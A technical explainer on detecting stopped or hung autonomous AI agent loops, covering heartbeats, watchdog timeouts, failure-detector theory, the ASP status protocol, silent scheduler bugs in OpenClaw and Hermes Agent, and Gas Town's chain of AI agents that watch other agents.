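# Detecting when autonomous AI loops have stopped: watchdogs, heartbeats and the problem of monitoring the monitor

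## How an autonomous loop works and how it can stop

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run code, call other programs and send messages. Most people use agents in sessions that they open, follow and close themselves. An autonomous loop is a process that repeatedly starts an agent, gives it work and records the result, without a person starting each round. It can run for days on a server that nobody is watching. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, demonstrated such a loop in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem. They repeatedly proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum, for 800 hours in total, or almost 90 hours each if they divided the time evenly.

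Someone watching an agent will usually notice when it stops. When an autonomous loop stops, the usual sign is silence, but a healthy loop with nothing to report is also silent. Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with space probes and factory controllers, which had no operator standing by to press the reset button. They used a watchdog timer, a small circuit that counts down and reboots the computer unless the running program keeps restarting the count. Watchdogs for AI loops work on the same principle and differ mainly in how hard it is to choose the length of the countdown.

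A watchdog checks liveness, meaning that the loop keeps taking its steps. A stopped loop has lost liveness even if everything it did before it stopped was correct. A stop that produces no error or alarm is a silent failure.

### One round, from scheduler to stored state

In a loop meant to make a program run faster, a *scheduler* decides when the next round starts, for instance every ten minutes, and wakes the agent with a timed prompt, called a wake-up turn. (Some agent products call this prompt a heartbeat, but it is different from the heartbeat signal described below.) A *dispatcher* then takes a waiting item from a queue, such as a slow sorting routine, marks it as taken and assigns it to the agent. The agent reads the code, changes it, runs the tests and ends its turn. Next, a *scorer* measures the changed program's speed, compares it with the best version so far, and keeps or discards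 the change. Finally, the loop writes the verdict, the code and a log entry to its *stored state*, which may be a database or a folder of files. The next round starts from this stored state because the agent may remember nothing of the last round.

A small loop can run all of this in one script. In a larger loop, each part is a separate program, possibly on a separate machine, and the dispatcher or the scorer may be an AI agent. Each part depends on the one before it, so when one stops, the visible sign is often that another part no longer receives input.

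### What an observer sees when a part stops

A part can stop in four ways. It can crash, which removes its process from the operating system's list. It can hang, so that the process stays on the list and keeps its memory and locks but takes no further step. It can skip its turn, either because a condition for running was not met or because a marker left over from an earlier round indicates that work is still in progress. Or it can keep running but produce nothing. A check that only tests whether the process exists will detect only the crash.

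Seen through the loop's output alone, a crash and a hang are usually the same thing:

| Part | Crashes or hangs | Skips its turn | Runs but produces nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | The log ends at the last round | The log has a gap of one interval | Timer events appear with no round behind them |
| Dispatcher | Agents wake and find no work | One item waits a round longer | Agents get the same item again and again |
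| Agent | A task stays open, like any long task | A round ends at once, with no action | Transcripts and costs grow, and no result survives |
| Scorer | Results get no verdict, or count as rejected | One result has no score | Every result gets the same score |

A dispatcher or scorer failure is easy to miss because the rest of the loop stays busy. When the dispatcher dies, the scheduler still fires and the agents still wake, but each agent finds no assignment and ends its turn. Their logs match those of a loop that has finished all its work. An observer can detect the fault by counting the waiting items directly in the stored state. If agents are idle while forty items wait, work isn't being assigned. But if the dispatcher also creates the items, the queue will be empty and this check won't detect the fault.

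When the scorer stops working, the symptoms depend on how the loop handles a missing score. If the loop waits, unscored results pile up and somebody may notice. Many programs, however, treat a missing value as zero or as a failed test. A loop that does this discards every change, good or bad, and its record looks like a run of poor ideas. Healthy loops also have bad runs, so it takes a long time to tell the difference from the record alone. If a working scorer accepts one change in ten and the rounds are independent, the probability of twenty rejections in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. The probability falls below 1 percent only after 44 rejections, which take more than seven hours with ten-minute rounds. Giving the scorer a change already known to be good would show within one round whether it works.

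A loop can also fail because it cannot save its state. If the disk is full, the agent and the scorer may keep running, but every round starts from the same old data because nothing new is written to the file. A monitor that keeps its own records on that disk fails too. A single fault that disables both a process and its monitor is called a common cause.

### Being alive, being healthy and having work

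A single word such as "running" cannot cover all these conditions. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) propose dividing it into more specific statuses. ASP is a draft format in which agents send short status messages to a central server, where operators or other programs can read the combined picture. It is at version 0.1 and no standards body has reviewed it, so for now its value is in the distinctions it draws.

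ASP records an agent's *lifecycle*, *health* and *task* state separately, along with two further dimensions that cover turn-taking in conversations and restrictions imposed by a supervisor. Lifecycle covers whether the agent is present: online, idle, busy, paused, crashed, or "unreachable" once its messages have stopped. Health covers whether it can do its job. An agent that has used up its token budget, or whose model provider is limiting its requests, is alive but unable to work. Each task has its own state and may be queued, in progress, waiting for a person's approval, or finished. Silence is expected from an online, healthy agent whose task is awaiting approval, but it deserves attention when the task is "working".

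ASP uses that difference to detect hung agents. An agent can include a counter in its status messages and raise it after each completed step, such as a model call or a tool call. If the agent has a task in progress and the counter has not risen for longer than a limit the agent declared in advance, the server marks its health as "stalled". Tasks that are waiting by design do not trigger the mark. Other tests are needed to detect an agent that repeats a useless call, because each completed call still raises the counter.

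### Heartbeats and probes

A watcher can learn about a process in two ways. The process can send the watcher a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still running, or the watcher can send the process a probe, a request that calls for an answer.

A heartbeat proves only that the code sending it was running a moment ago and that the message got through. Many programs send heartbeats from a separate thread, which runs alongside the main work and keeps signalling even when that work is stuck. Gosmar and colleagues therefore recommend that an agent send its heartbeats from its main work loop.

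A successful probe shows that the code answering it was running and reachable. Like the heartbeat thread, that code may be separate from the code that does the work. Probes also require the agent to accept incoming connections, which an agent behind a firewall often cannot do, though it can nearly always send messages out. When every observer polls every agent, traffic grows with the number of observers multiplied by the number of agents.

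The two work better together. When an agent misses its deadline under ASP, the server may send a single probe. If no answer comes, the agent or its machine is probably down. If an answer comes, Gosmar and colleagues take it as a sign of a fault in the reporting path. That reading is slightly too optimistic, because an agent whose main loop has hung while its web endpoint still responds would also miss its deadline and answer the probe.

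Between two rounds of an autonomous loop, there may be no agent process running to send a heartbeat. For such agents, the ASP draft recommends that a lasting component, such as the hosting platform, report on their behalf. The heartbeat is then direct evidence that the component is running, but only indirect evidence about the agent.

Ordinary telemetry cannot reliably show that an agent has stopped. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for logs and measurements, tolerates lost records by design. A missing record may mean that nothing happened, that the system left it out through sampling to save space, or that the agent has stopped. A heartbeat is useful because the sender and receiver follow a schedule set in advance.

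### How long detection takes

Suppose a process sends a heartbeat every *T* minutes and network delay is small enough to ignore. A watchdog checks the age of the last heartbeat every *c* minutes and raises an alarm if it is at least τ minutes old, where τ is longer than *T*.

Start the clock at the last heartbeat. The process stops at some moment *s* between 0 and *T*, since otherwise it would have sent another one. The silence reaches the threshold at time τ, whatever *s* was. The next look comes at most *c* minutes later, so the alarm goes off between τ and τ + *c*, and the delay is that time minus *s*. It is shortest when the process stops just before its next heartbeat was due and the watchdog happens to look at exactly τ. It is longest when the process stops right after a heartbeat and the watchdog has looked just before the threshold. Hence

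τ − *T* ≤ detection delay ≤ τ + *c*.

If a loop sends a heartbeat every 10 minutes (*T*) and a monitor checks every 5 minutes (*c*) whether the last heartbeat is more than 30 minutes old (τ), the alarm sounds 20 to 35 minutes after the loop stops. If stops and checks fall at random within their intervals, the average delay is τ − *T*/2 + *c*/2, or 27.5 minutes.

More frequent heartbeats shorten the delay only if the threshold is also lowered, which they make safe to do. At *T* = 5 and the same threshold, the range becomes 25 to 35 minutes, which is slightly worse. ASP sets its default threshold at 2.5 heartbeat intervals, enough to tolerate one lost message and some jitter. In the draft's worked example, an agent with a ten-second interval sends its last message at 17:01:39, and the server marks it unreachable 25 seconds later, at 17:02:04. The agent may have died at any point in the first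 ten of those seconds, so the true delay was between 15 and 25 seconds.

If the agent in the ten-minute example begins a healthy 45-minute turn and sends no heartbeat until it finishes, the watchdog receives no heartbeats during the turn, just as it would after a crash. The same formula therefore applies, and the alarm sounds 20 to 35 minutes into the turn, while the agent still has at least ten minutes of work left. This is a false alarm, because nothing has failed. Raising τ to 60 minutes would prevent it, but a real crash would then go unnoticed for 50 to 65 minutes.

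### Slow or dead

No choice of τ removes the problem entirely. A system is asynchronous when nothing limits how long a message may travel, how far clocks may drift or how long a process may take over one step. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* proves that in such a system, every protocol for getting processes to agree on a single value can run forever without finishing, even if only one process is faulty. Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996) traces results of this kind to the difficulty of determining whether a process has crashed or is only "very slow".

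A watchdog cannot reliably tell a crashed process from a slow one by the messages it receives. Suppose a process either crashes at noon or begins a step at noon that will outlast the watchdog's timeout. Up to the moment it decides, the watchdog has received the same messages in both cases, so it must reach the same conclusion in both, and that conclusion will be wrong in one of them. A longer timeout does not help, because a step can always take longer still.

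Chandra and Toueg responded by accepting detectors that make mistakes and asking which mistakes are tolerable. Each detector keeps a list of processes it suspects have crashed, and they judge it by two requirements. *Completeness* means that the detector eventually suspects every crashed process permanently, which limits missed failures. *Accuracy* limits false alarms. In its strongest form, the detector must never suspect a process before it crashes. Few practical systems can promise that, so Chandra and Toueg also define weaker forms, which require only that at least one correct process is never suspected, or that false alarms eventually stop.

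Completeness and accuracy are each of little use alone. A detector that suspects every process forever is complete but useless, as Chandra and Toueg point out, and one that never suspects any process is perfectly accurate but just as useless. Completeness also sets no deadline, so a watchdog that detects a crash after a month still satisfies it. Detection delay is therefore a third quantity to choose when running a loop, along with misses and false alarms.

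For practical use, they describe a scheme that adjusts its timeouts after errors. Every process regularly sends a message to show that it is alive. If one sends nothing for too long, the others add it to their lists of suspects. If they later receive a message from it, they remove it from their lists and lengthen their timeout for that process. In a fully asynchronous system, these false suspicions can continue forever, but in many real systems the timeout eventually becomes long enough to prevent them. In ASP, any new message from an unreachable agent also restores its status, but the timeout stays at a fixed multiple of the heartbeat interval.

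Wrongly suspecting that a process has crashed does not have to harm it. Chandra and Toueg require that a correct process be able to continue as specified even if all the others suspect it. They contrast this with Isis, an earlier system for fault-tolerant computing, which made wrong suspicions true by forcing the suspected process to crash. A watchdog that kills and restarts a slow agent follows the Isis approach, and in the example above it would destroy up to 35 minutes of good work.

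### Why agents make it harder

Lengthening the timeout after each mistake works less well for agents, because their longest legitimate silences are much longer than their typical ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works in one turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell back somewhat. A timeout long enough for all but one turn in a thousand would therefore be some sixty times the length of an ordinary turn, and the right value almost doubled in about three months. These sessions were interactive. Unattended loops may well have a different spread, but there is little reason to expect a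 narrower one.

The person using an agent was often also its watchdog. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions sampled by Anthropic, and put 17 percent in a group where the agent was "slow, hanging, or excessive". This group includes both slow and hung agents, and the users who interrupted them may often have been unable to tell which they had. An autonomous loop has no user watching it to guess whether it has hung.

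Heartbeats sent during a turn remove much of the difficulty. ASP effectively requires them, because the longest interval an agent may declare is 300 seconds, and the default rule therefore counts it as unreachable after at most twelve and a half minutes of silence. An agent that makes hundreds of short calls can easily send a heartbeat between them. But if heartbeats come from the main loop, as recommended, an agent that waits an hour for a single tool to return may not be able to send any during that time. Sending them from a separate thread avoids this, but they can then again continue after the work has stopped. For the progress counter, ASP leaves the waiting limit to each agent and, where useful, to each type of task, since generating images or 3D content can take far longer than producing text. This helps as long as someone knows the right limit beforehand.

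Rare mistakes become routine when there are many agents. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's main internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* notes that Anthropic does not claim full autonomy in any area it measured, that people supervise even the work Claude "leads", and that an online monitor checks every action before it takes effect. But that monitor has nothing to check when an agent stops acting, and no staff could follow 30,000 agents one by one. If each agent completed one turn an hour, and one turn in a thousand outlasted the threshold, a watchdog would raise 30 false alarms every hour. People who receive that many alarms soon stop reading them, and then a real stop goes unnoticed even though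 the watchdog raised an alarm.

Watchdogs can stop too. ASP makes its monitoring agents send heartbeats like all its other agents, so a dead one leaves a visible gap. But those heartbeats go to the status server, and if that server hangs, its stream of updates goes quiet, just as it does when there is little to report. Any monitor can fail, and a failed one can look exactly like one that has found nothing wrong. Each monitor therefore seems to need another to watch it, and so on, unless the designer ends the chain, for instance by having two monitors check each other or by having a person expect a regular message.

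## OpenClaw: a scheduler that stops without an error

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computer or a rented server. Its core is the gateway, a background process that connects messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack to an agent that can act for its owner, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains. The gateway also contains the scheduler. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, scheduled jobs run inside the gateway process and start only while it is running. The developers publish their code changes and tests, so readers can trace, step by step, several cases in 2026 in which the scheduler stopped without an error.

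### A heartbeat that wakes the agent

OpenClaw uses "heartbeat" to mean a wake-up turn in which the agent goes through a short checklist and reports anything that needs the owner's attention. In October 2026, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gave the default interval as 30 minutes, or an hour with some ways of signing in to Anthropic's models. If the agent finds nothing to report, it answers NO_REPLY and the gateway sends no message. At the 30-minute interval, the agent can therefore run 48 turns in a day without the owner receiving a message.

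Unlike a health signal, this heartbeat produces a message only when something is wrong or needs a decision. The newest documentation drops the confusing name. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes how each heartbeat becomes an ordinary scheduled job, with new installations getting one called "Proactive check". The signals that test whether connections are alive remain a separate system.

Each turn is a full model call that can carry about 100,000 tokens of conversation history, so the gateway skips turns that seem pointless. Under the October rules, it skips a turn outside the owner's chosen hours, while the agent is busy, when the checklist is empty, when the owner has switched off all forms of output, or when it has no address to send a message to. Some of these conditions can last indefinitely. If the chosen hours start and end at the same time, every moment falls outside them and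 the heartbeat never runs. Emptying the checklist also stops the turns, although deleting it does not. Once one agent has its own heartbeat settings, agents without them no longer get heartbeats. The newest version removes the rule about missing addresses, so the turn now runs and the gateway treats the undelivered message as a delivery failure.

OpenClaw's heartbeats had their own timer until August 2026, when the developers moved them into the scheduler that runs all other jobs, in *v2026.8.1*. According to the October documentation, "There is no separate heartbeat fallback timer." If the owner disables the scheduler, the gateway logs a warning at startup and scheduled heartbeats stop. The agent still answers messages, so it may seem to be working normally.

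### A late cleanup removes the wake handler

The old heartbeat timer belonged to a piece of code called the runner. When the timer fired, the runner requested a turn from a second piece of code, which called the runner's *wake handler*, the function that carries out the turn. That second piece could store only one handler.

The fault appeared when the gateway replaced its runner during a reload. The new runner registered its handler in place of the old one. Then the old runner's cleanup ran late and removed the new handler without checking whose it was. When the new runner's timer next fired, the program found no handler and returned without an error or a log entry. Each timer fired only once and the handler had to set the next one, so no further scheduled heartbeat could run until something registered a handler again, such as another reload or a restart.

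OpenClaw's fix number 15108 gives each registration a number, and a cleanup can now remove a handler only if that number is still current. The developers test this by starting one runner, starting a second, stopping the first and moving a simulated clock forward by 30 minutes and one second. The test passes if the second runner has run exactly once. The changelog lists the fix in the release after version 2026.2.12. It does not describe any affected installation, so the length of these stops is unknown.

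The status commands would have helped little. The April 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Automation troubleshooting* lists "ran" as a healthy result for the last heartbeat. After the handler disappeared, the command that reports this result would presumably have kept returning the last successful turn, and only the result's age would have revealed the stop. The scheduler for other jobs still had its own timer at that point and could have looked healthy.

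### Jobs that moved on without running

OpenClaw's scheduler had a different fault in early 2026. It stores a next run time for each recurring job. When its timer fires, it should start every job that is due and then calculate the following run. According to OpenClaw's *fix(cron): prevent recomputeNextRuns from skipping due jobs in onTimer*, number 9823, it calculated the following run first and so skipped jobs that were due.

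The scheduler recalculated each job's next run time, always choosing a moment in the future, before it checked which jobs were due. If a daily job was due at 9:00 and the timer fired five milliseconds late, as timers normally do, the scheduler moved the job to 9:00 the next day and then found nothing due. The same thing happened the next morning, so recurring jobs never ran, although each one always had a plausible next run time.

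Other parts of the program used the same recalculation, so correcting the order did not end the problem. Before OpenClaw's *fix*, number 15905, repairing the schedule of one edited job could also move unrelated jobs that were already due. OpenClaw's *fix(cron): prevent list/status from silently skipping recurring jobs*, number 16201, addressed the same problem in the commands that owners use to inspect the scheduler. If an owner listed the jobs after one had become due but before the timer fired, the listing moved that job to its next scheduled time and the due run was lost, leaving 48 hours between runs of a daily job.

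CoClaw, a help site for OpenClaw users, describes the symptoms as an empty run history and a next run time that advances as if the job had run. It also describes a variant in which jobs run when the gateway starts and then stop until the next restart. This variant is especially misleading because an owner who restarts the gateway sees the jobs run and may conclude that the restart fixed the scheduler.

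The April troubleshooting page lists an enabled scheduler and a future wake time as signs of health. A scheduler that postpones every job passes both checks. The page's third check, a run history that shows either a result or a reason for skipping, would have exposed the fault.

### Stops that users reported

The evidence for several later stops comes from users. SynapseAI, a site that collects fixes for agent errors, summarizes two of their reports. *Heartbeat timer stops after first batch*, based on issue 31139, describes a timer that fired once, served every agent that was due and then did not start again until the owner restarted the gateway. *Gateway Heartbeat timer stops after 1-2 triggers (introduced in v2026.3.8)*, based on issue 45772, describes a heartbeat that stopped after one or two turns. The site attributes both to a "gateway, skill, or agent configuration issue", which is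 too broad to identify the cause.

The workaround for the first report is a script that requests an immediate heartbeat every ten minutes. It bypasses the stopped timer, but it runs in the same container (an isolated environment for programs) as the gateway and stops if the container does. For the second report, users can schedule an ordinary job every half hour during the day to do the heartbeat's work. This helped because heartbeats and ordinary jobs had separate timers at the time. Since August, they have shared a scheduler, so one fault can stop both.

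*How to Detect Cron Failures in AI Agent Systems*, an account by a user named anicca, describes an OpenClaw gateway with 43 scheduled jobs. One of them, a stand-up report, last ran at 9:00 on March 4. The user discovered this 83 hours later, at 20:00 on March 7, while checking something else. The job was set up to send a Slack message only when it succeeded, so its failure produced no message.

anicca then added a monitoring job that raises an alert when any job has not run for 24 hours. That single threshold fits badly, because the intervals of the 43 jobs range from five minutes to 24 hours. A five-minute job would miss 288 runs before the alert, while a daily job that started a few minutes late could cause a false alarm. A separate threshold for each job, somewhat longer than its interval, would avoid both. If the same gateway runs the monitoring job, however, a stopped scheduler stops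 the monitor too.

### What a record of each run can show

If a heartbeat was due at 10:00 and the owner has received no message, the agent may have found nothing to report, the scheduler may have skipped the turn, the timer may have stopped, or the message may not have been delivered. The owner cannot tell these cases apart. The agent cannot work out later from memory what happened, because it has no knowledge of a turn that never began.

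A record of each run can separate most of these cases. In OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, the run history stores whether the job ran, whether the whole request succeeded, and why the gateway deliberately sent no message. Together with the next run time, these entries distinguish five kinds of silence:

| What happened | Entry in the run history | Next run time in the job list |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found nothing to report | Successful run, with the reason for the silence | In the future |
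| The scheduler skipped the turn | Skipped, with a reason | In the future |
| The agent's message did not arrive | Successful run, but failed completion | In the future |
| The scheduler postponed the job without running it | None | In the future |
| The timer died | None | In the past |

The last row depends on fix 16201. Before that fix, listing the jobs could move an overdue job's scheduled time into the future, hiding that it was overdue. A scheduled time in the past suggests that the scheduler has stopped but doesn't prove it, because the job may be waiting for another to finish.

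Finding a missing entry requires knowing which entries to expect. A half-hourly job with no restriction on its hours should have 48 entries a day, including skipped turns. If there are only 20, the scheduler missed some turns or failed to record them. If there are 48 but all were skipped because of the chosen hours, the scheduler is working but the heartbeat has stopped in practice. The gateway deletes finished entries after seven days, so a job that stopped two weeks ago has an empty history, just like a new one. OpenClaw includes the time of the last run in the job's summary, which can still distinguish the two.

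### Alerts that run inside the gateway

The developers have made many of these failures easier to see. According to the October version of OpenClaw's *Automation troubleshooting*, a missing heartbeat handler, the condition behind fix 15108, now causes a skipped run with the reason "handler-unavailable". The August release also keeps pending wake-ups when the gateway replaces a handler, and after a restart it recovers jobs that the gateway missed. Owners can turn off this catch-up for recurring jobs to avoid outdated reminders, but they then lose the missed work.

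The gateway can also alert the owner after a chosen number of consecutive errors, a feature introduced in OpenClaw's *feat(cron): configurable failure alerts for repeated job errors*, number 24789. In the August release, alerts with a configured destination go out by default after two consecutive failures, at least an hour apart. After ten consecutive execution failures, a recurring job disables itself and the gateway gives instructions for re-enabling it. Failed deliveries do not count toward the ten.

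These alerts work well for a job that starts and then fails, for example because its model provider rejects the request. But a job that never starts produces no result, so it isn't counted as a failure. If the timer stops or the scheduler keeps postponing a job, the failure count can stay at zero indefinitely.

The scheduler has its own watchdog. OpenClaw's *fix(cron): keep watchdog timer armed during ticks* sets a reserve timer while the scheduler works through its jobs, so that it wakes again even if one of them takes very long. But the reserve timer runs inside the gateway, like the scheduler, and Node.js, which runs OpenClaw, normally handles timers on the same thread as the rest of the program. If some code blocks that thread for days, the scheduler, the reserve timer and the alerts all freeze, even though the operating system still lists the gateway as running.

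If the gateway process crashes or its machine loses power, its alerts stop too. If the network fails, the gateway may detect a failed job but be unable to tell the owner. A full disk could also block alerts, because since August the gateway has sent a failure alert only after storing the run's result. Each of these faults can stop both a job and the alert about it, so only a watchdog outside the gateway, preferably on another machine, can reliably report them. The watchdog should wait for a signal from a scheduled job that has actually run.

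### How Hermes Agent handles missed ticks

Hermes Agent, a similar system from Nous Research, also calls a wake-up turn a "heartbeat". According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, if the agent was busy or the process was not running for several intervals, the agent afterwards gets one turn for all the missed ticks, and the next interval starts from that turn.

If an hourly heartbeat last ran at 10:00 and the process was down from 10:10 to 14:25, Hermes would miss four ticks. It would run one turn soon after 14:25 and the next about an hour later. One turn is enough for the agent, because checking the same inbox four times in a row would yield nothing new. But an observer cannot tell from the number of turns how many ticks Hermes missed, and the next turn no longer falls on the hour, so a watchdog should calculate its deadline from the last actual turn.

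Scheduled jobs are handled differently from heartbeats. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* describes a scheduler that checks for due jobs every 60 seconds by default, runs each occurrence of a recurring job at most once, and accounts for every occurrence, including those missed during a restart. OpenClaw also makes this distinction. Under its October rules, a plain heartbeat that finds the agent busy waits for the next tick, while recurring jobs missed during downtime catch up by default.

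Silent replies are ambiguous in Hermes too. According to Nous Research's *Cron Troubleshooting*, a job that runs but delivers nothing may have a faulty destination, may have produced no output, or may have returned a marker that makes the gateway suppress delivery. The merged turn cannot alert the owner during the outage because it comes only after the process is running again.

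## Gas Town: AI agents that watch other agents

OpenClaw's alerts run inside the gateway, so they stop when the gateway stops. Gas Town separates the watchers from what they watch, and most of its watchers are AI agents themselves. Steve Yegge, a programmer and blogger, released Gas Town at the start of 2026 for people who run many coding agents at once. In *Welcome to Gas Town*, Yegge (2026) complains that with so many agents, work gets lost and it is hard to track which one is doing what. According to Gas Town (2026), the system comfortably handles 20 to 30 agents, which is too many for one person to follow on a screen.

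A person gives instructions to the Mayor, an agent that divides up the work and assigns it to worker agents called polecats. Each project has a Refinery, which merges finished code, and a Witness, which looks for stuck workers. Another agent, the Deacon, continuously patrols all the projects. Each agent normally runs in its own tmux session. Tmux keeps a terminal open even when no window is attached to it, so other programs can read its screen and type into it.

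### The Daemon, Boot and the Deacon

If the Deacon hangs, the patrol stops, so Gas Town's *Daemon/Boot/Deacon Watchdog Chain* places two more watchers above the Deacon. The Daemon is an ordinary Go program. Every three minutes it starts Boot, a new AI agent whose only job is to decide whether to wake the Deacon. Boot checks whether the Deacon's session exists, how old its last heartbeat is, whether it has mail waiting and what its terminal shows. It then acts or does nothing, and exits. The Daemon also checks the Deacon's heartbeat itself, in case Boot fails, and makes sure that the Witnesses and Refineries are running.

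The Deacon's heartbeat is a small file. At the start of each patrol, the Deacon writes the time, the number of the patrol and a count of healthy and unhealthy agents into it. (Gas Town also calls the Daemon's three-minute tick a heartbeat.)

Boot runs only briefly, which limits the damage when it fails. While it runs, a marker file keeps the Daemon from starting a second Boot, but the marker expires after five minutes. If Boot hangs, the Daemon skips the next tick and should start a replacement on the following one, six minutes after the first Boot began. A fresh agent also costs less than a permanent one because it has no long conversation history.

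The Deacon builds up a history, so after a number of patrols it writes a summary, mails it to its successor and ends its session. The Daemon starts the successor at its next tick. Until then, for up to three minutes, no Deacon is running, which looks like a crash from outside. Mistaking this handoff for a crash does no harm, because the right response to both is to start a new session.

### One hang, minute by minute

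Suppose the Deacon writes its heartbeat at 12:00 and hangs immediately afterwards, with its session still open. The Daemon happens to tick at 12:01 and every three minutes after that. Boot acts on the age of the heartbeat, and so does the Daemon's own check, but their limits differ:

| Tick | Age of heartbeat | Boot | Daemon's own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:01 and 12:04 | 1 and 4 minutes | Does nothing | Fresh |
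| 12:07, 12:10 and 12:13 | 7 to 13 minutes | Sends a reminder if mail is waiting | Stale |
| 12:16 and 12:19 | 16 and 19 minutes | Sends a wake message | Stale |
| 12:22 | 22 minutes | Sends a wake message | Very stale: prods the Deacon |

Two of the project's pages give different limits for when a silent Deacon counts as very stale because they describe different monitors. *Daemon/Boot/Deacon Watchdog Chain* gives Boot's limit, 15 minutes, and Gas Town's *Heartbeats* gives the Daemon's, 20 minutes, so the Daemon acts only if Boot has failed to solve the problem. With three-minute ticks, Boot's first unconditional message comes 15 to 18 minutes after the last heartbeat and the Daemon's comes after 20 to 23 minutes, plus the time Boot needs to start and decide.

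These limits are suitable only if a healthy patrol is short. The Deacon writes its heartbeat only when a patrol starts, so a patrol that takes 25 minutes would trigger both messages even if nothing was wrong. A needless message does little harm, so the tight limits are easier to justify than they would be for a watchdog that kills the process it monitors.

A message is also a weak remedy for a real hang. Boot sends its reminder and its wake message with the same command, and the wake message only asks the Deacon to check its inbox. This can help an agent that has finished its turn and is idle, but an agent waiting for a tool that never returns may not read the message. Boot's decision table has no entry for a Deacon that keeps its session open but does not respond to repeated wake messages. When the system cannot recover, Gas Town relies on mail to a person.

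If tmux is unavailable, ordinary code takes over Boot's job. The code cannot read terminals or send messages, so it restarts the Deacon when the heartbeat is stale. Under the published rules, this fallback would end the 12:00 hang without any AI judgement, while Boot in its normal mode might keep sending messages instead of restarting the Deacon.

### Three requests before a session ends

Gas Town's *Dog Infrastructure* describes a separate procedure for ending a suspect session. It begins when an agent files a "death warrant", which names the session, the reason and the agent that requested it. A small routine, called a dog, types a message into the session asking the agent there to reply "ALIVE". It waits 60 seconds, then looks for the word in the terminal. If the word is there, the dog cancels the warrant. Otherwise it asks again and waits 120 seconds, then asks a last time and waits 240.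 If the agent hasn't answered after these seven minutes, the dog kills the session.

By default, five dogs can work at once, and further warrants wait in a queue. If six sessions hang at the same time, the sixth may therefore last 14 minutes after its warrant is filed.

The code in Gas Town's *Dog Pool Architecture for Concurrent Shutdown Dances* probably has a flaw. The dog searches the last 50 lines of the terminal for "ALIVE", but its own request contains that word. If the terminal displays the request, as terminals usually do with typed text, the dog finds the word there and does not shut down the session, even if the agent is dead. This is inferred from the design code, not from a reported incident. The dog could avoid the problem by asking for an answer that the request doesn't contain, such as the sum of two numbers.

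It is also unclear what keeps the dogs running. The design has Boot manage them, but Boot exits as soon as it has decided what to do about the Deacon. Each dog saves its state to disk, and after an interruption the next Boot restarts the current attempt. If a new Boot took over every three minutes, the final four-minute wait would restart each time and never finish, so the dog would never kill the session. The dogs need a host that keeps running after Boot exits. The design recommends a separate software package for them, but the package list of version 1.0.0 doesn't include one with the recommended name, so the procedure may never have run in this form.

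Even a correct version could kill a working agent. An agent may not read new messages during a long test run, and seven minutes is much shorter than the longest turns Anthropic measured in Claude Code, which lasted more than 45 minutes. The three requests give a busy agent more chances to answer only if it pauses to read them.

### Does a watchdog need to reason?

Gas Town's developers considered two alternatives to Boot. In one, the Deacon would decide for itself whether it should be awake. They rejected this because a hung Deacon cannot detect that it has hung. That is true of the agent, but a timer on a separate thread of the agent's program can detect that the main work has stopped, as long as the process is still running.

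In the other, the Daemon would watch the agents directly, with no AI in the health checks. The developers rejected this too, arguing that ordinary code cannot interpret terminal output and so cannot tell a stuck agent from one that is "thinking deeply". They also argued that fixed limits are too crude for deciding when to call a person and when to force a restart.

Klabnik's *how to think about gas town* traces the design to Erlang, a programming language whose established method for keeping programs running is the supervisor, a process that starts other processes and restarts them when they exit. An Erlang supervisor is ordinary code that reacts to an unambiguous event. A hung agent does not exit, so Gas Town's developers needed more than this kind of supervisor.

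A terminal can reveal more than a heartbeat does. If it shows a request for permission to run a command and nobody is there to answer, the agent is stuck, however recent its heartbeat is. An AI agent can recognize such a request even in wording that no programmer anticipated. But the screen can look the same whether a call to a model will return in a minute or never. Reading the screen doesn't help in that case, and Boot faces the same uncertainty that Chandra and Toueg described for any failure detector.

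Boot's decision table also requires little reasoning. Boot looks at the terminal, but all four entries in the table depend only on whether the session exists, how old the heartbeat is and whether mail is waiting, so a few lines of Go could apply them. Boot may depart from the table because of what it sees in the terminal, for example if the Deacon is halfway through a long report, and this is presumably what the developers want. *Daemon/Boot/Deacon Watchdog Chain* gives no figures on how often Boot does so, or how often it is right.

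The Daemon ticks every three minutes, so it starts Boot up to 480 times a day. Under the rules in the table, Boot does nothing when the heartbeat is less than five minutes old. The Daemon already reads the heartbeat's age, so it could start Boot only when the heartbeat is at least five minutes old or the session is missing. The outcome under those rules would be the same, with far fewer Boot runs. The developers' argument for using judgement would still apply to the runs that remain.

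An AI watchdog can also fail for the same reason as the agent it watches. If Boot and the Deacon use the same model provider, an outage or an exhausted quota stops both. The Daemon's own check still runs because it needs no model, but in normal mode it can only message an agent that cannot respond.

The termination procedure brings the developers close to the position they rejected. They decided that it needed no AI sessions, since each step consists of sending a message, starting a timer or searching for a word. The procedure avoids having to interpret a terminal by asking the agent a question with a recognizable answer. An agent may exercise judgement earlier, when it decides to file the warrant, but in the design's own example the Deacon files one because a session did not answer a health check, which a program could also have established. *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town* describes the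 system as having no logic in code, so that every decision uses tokens. That description fits Boot, but the system makes its most drastic decision, whether to kill a session, by searching for a word.

### Watching only whether a log grows

Bernstein, another program that assigns work to coding agents, makes the same check without AI. Bernstein's *ProgressWatch* describes a component that decides whether an agent is "stuck or just thinking" by checking whether the agent's session log has grown or has a newer modification time, without reading its contents. Either change counts as progress. After 120 seconds without a change, the component records a stall, and after 300 seconds it recommends that Bernstein kill the agent.

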